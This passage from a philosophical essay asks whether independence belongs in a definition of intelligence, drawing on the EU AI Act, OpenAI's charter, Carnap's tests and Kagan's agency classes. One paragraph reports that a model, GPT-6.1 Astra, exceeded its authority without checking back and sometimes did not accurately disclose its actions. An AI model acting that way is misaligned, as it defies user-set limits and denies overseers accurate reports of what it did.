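All of these can run without anyone stepping in, so none is excluded for lack of independence. The cloud program shows that learning from data doesn't guarantee inclusion either.

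Chess engines fall on both sides of the line. Among the excluded systems, the Commission describes a chess program that uses *minimax*, which means looking ahead on the assumption that each player will make the best available move. Deep Blue worked largely this way. But the Commission also lists search methods among the techniques that can make something an AI system, and gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. On that reading, MYCIN would qualify and Deep Blue might not. AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, would qualify easily, though all three systems worked only on problems people gave them.

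According to the Commission, whether an output is a recommendation or a decision depends on what people do with it. When a recruitment system names a candidate, that output is a recommendation if a person then evaluates it and a decision if the employer's software applies it automatically. The system counts as AI in both cases, which fits the view that much of a system's independence comes from the people around it.

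A definition this broad would be a poor account of intelligence, but its purpose in the Act is to cover the systems that might harm people. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will have no obligations under the Act. Lawyers at the firm Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU*, complain that the guidelines leave many cases unclear, though they think the question makes little practical difference outside the regulated uses. Autonomy matters more later, when a developer has to decide how closely people should oversee a system. A measure of independence that is separate from any measure of ability is useful for that decision.

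### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter still requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", a much higher standard than the AI Act's. In April 2026, the company's chief executive restated its mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which says that AGI should benefit all of humanity but doesn't define AGI. The only autonomy Altman mentions is that of OpenAI's users. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) interprets the new principles as a move away from AGI and towards questions of power.

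The charter doesn't explain what "highly autonomous" means, but OpenAI's other statements narrow it down. *Built for broad benefit* says that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing", which seems to reserve the choice of goals for people. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues for keeping people in control and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them, which rules out giving a machine final authority. That leaves the autonomy to work unsupervised and to choose how to achieve a goal.

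OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra fit this reading. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra works directly inside software instead of only recommending what a person should do next. In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a three-dimensional game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. People give assistants tasks like these, so if Astra belongs to an "AGI era", AGI doesn't require a machine that chooses its own goals.

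When OpenAI needed a measure of how capable a model is, it preferred one that involves hardly any independence. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits on *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

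where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first piece that actually came next, and so on for all *n* pieces. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The model doesn't choose any actions in this test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model chooses its means as it reasons, so part of what perplexity doesn't capture is this choice.

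More independence doesn't always make a better system. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model could exceed its authority without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions. Exceeding one's authority is a form of independence, and OpenAI counted it against the model. This shows that the model's independence and ability needed separate assessments, but not that the model was less intelligent.

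### Carnap's tests

A supporter of the criterion might answer that scientific definitions often depart from ordinary usage, so a few odd results in a table prove little. Carnap gave this kind of argument some structure. He wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, and he thought it made no good sense to ask whether such a replacement was correct. The question was whether it was satisfactory, or more satisfactory than the alternatives. He proposed four tests:

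1. *Similarity.* The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people have used the old one.
2. *Exactness.* The rules for using it should be precise.
3. *Fruitfulness.* It should help people to state many general truths.
4. *Simplicity.* It should be as simple as the other three tests allow.

Chen applies these tests to six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. Independence isn't one of the six, but the same tests can be applied to it.

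Carnap's example of an acceptable departure from ordinary usage was the word "fish", which people once used for whales and dolphins as well. Zoologists stopped including these animals because a narrower concept allowed them to say more that was true of all fish. Excluding the obedient expert from the class of intelligent things could also be acceptable if it led to comparable discoveries. Otherwise it is a mistake about how people use the word "intelligent". The choice-of-means criterion, by contrast, departs very little from ordinary usage, apart from the doubt about AlphaFold.

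"Independent decision-making" is inexact as it stands, because it has at least four meanings. Carnap faced a similar problem with "probability". He found that people who argued about its definition were often discussing two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. He concluded that no broader concept covered both, and that anyone using the word should say which one they meant.

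Chen adds that a word should mean the same thing for people and machines. He gives the example of "memory", which someone can add to a computer but not to a person. "Autonomous" has a similar problem, because it can describe an adult who runs her own life or a lawnmower that cuts the grass while its owner is out.

### A measurable condition for agency

Kagan and colleagues offer a way to make part of the criterion exact. They propose a necessary condition for agency that researchers could measure in a brain, a computer or a dish of living neurons. Several of their reasons would appeal to a supporter of the criterion. Behaviour can be misleading, they argue, because two systems may do the same thing for quite different reasons, and a good poker player may lose through bad luck. They therefore look at how a system transforms the information it receives, and distinguish three classes:

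- A *Class I* system only reacts. It may make a signal larger or smaller, but apart from random noise, one can work out the input from the output.
- A *Class II* system has a memory, so its response can depend on past inputs, but its rule for responding never changes.
- A *Class III* system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done. In symbols, *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ), where *T*ₜ is the present rule, *R*ₜ is the present output, and *G* determines the next rule.

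A sound system can illustrate all three classes. A plain amplifier that doubles every signal is in Class I. A device that reports the average of its last two inputs is in Class II. An automatic volume control that starts by doubling its input, and halves that setting after any output above 8, is in Class III. If its first input is 5, the output is 10. If the next input is also 5, the output is only 5, because the rule has changed.

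Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Kagan and colleagues demonstrate the difference by simulating *memristors*, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through them. An ordinary memristor has memory but follows a fixed rule. They also designed one that adjusts its own sensitivity in response to its recent activity. When each received a steadily repeating signal, the ordinary memristor's plot of output against input kept tracing the same loop, while the adaptive one's loop gradually drifted.

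The condition is less exact than it appears. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, but "bang bang" is engineers' slang for on/off control. An on/off thermostat also doesn't fit their description of Class I, since nobody can work out a room's exact temperature just from knowing that the heating is on. In their simulation, a timer switches the thermostat between two settings regardless of its input, which isn't how a thermostat works. They also say they don't try to quantify adaptivity precisely, so they set no threshold at which a small drift becomes a change of rule.

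The line between Class II and Class III depends on how one describes a system. If the volume control's setting is treated as part of its memory, its rule becomes "multiply the input by the stored setting, and halve the setting if the result is above 8", and that rule never changes. Kagan and colleagues use this reasoning to keep the ordinary memristor in Class II, because its resistance varies but its governing equations do not. The equations that govern the adaptive memristor's sensitivity don't change either. Abel and colleagues described this dependence on a frame of reference. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea because it would mean agency is no longer an objective feature of a system, yet their own classes seem to need it.

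Even an exact version of the condition would test whether a system changes itself through experience, not whether it makes decisions independently. The obedient expert would pass, because her brain changes as she works, and so would a soldier who had never disobeyed an order. A chess engine with fixed programming would presumably fail, however long it played unsupervised. This property is closer to Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy than to any of the four senses in the table, and the European Commission would call it adaptiveness.

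### Fruitfulness and simplicity

Chen looks for two signs that a definition of intelligence will be fruitful. Researchers should be able to test it at reasonable cost, and a system that does better than another in the test should also tend to do better in similar real-world conditions. Final authority fails the second requirement badly, because an owner can grant or revoke it between the test and the first day of use. Unsupervised execution does nearly as badly, because a user can change it with a setting. Choice of means carries over better, because a system that finds good ways to reach a goal in a test will probably find them in similar work elsewhere.

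Independence can still be a useful concept when kept separate from intelligence. The scale of five user roles helps developers decide how much to leave to an agent, and researchers can then ask whether more capable systems get more freedom or need less help. If intelligence included independence by definition, the answers to such questions would be partly circular. For example, an employer who wanted to know whether her most intelligent staff deserved more discretion would first have to judge their intelligence without counting the discretion they already had.

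Carnap gave simplicity the least weight and used it mainly to choose between concepts that did equally well otherwise. Simplicity counts against adding even choice of means to a definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of hard problem, and nothing can solve such problems without choosing how to go about them, then the extra requirement excludes nothing new. Even if AlphaFold solves hard problems without making that choice, the requirement of breadth already excludes it because it solves only one kind. A supporter could reply that the criterion is still worth stating as a reminder of what solving a problem involves.

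Chen's preferred definition gives action a larger role, defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. He adds the second part because prediction alone would make two people who both foresee rain equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella. He also separates *reactive* prediction, which an outside event triggers, from *spontaneous* prediction, which needs no such trigger, and thinks that present AI systems mostly predict reactively. Both ideas should appeal to people who think an expert who never acts unasked is missing something.

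Someone who regards intelligence as an ability would say the two people may well be equally intelligent, and the one without an umbrella perhaps doesn't mind getting wet. Chen's definition also has difficulty with the paralysed person, because it requires an intelligent subject to choose and *perform* the action that leads to a better state. The paralysed person may foresee that the sun will soon be in her eyes and know that someone should close the blind, but she can't close it or ask anyone to. Read literally, the definition makes her less intelligent because she can't move, although Chen meant his example of the man in the robot to show that physical powers don't count.
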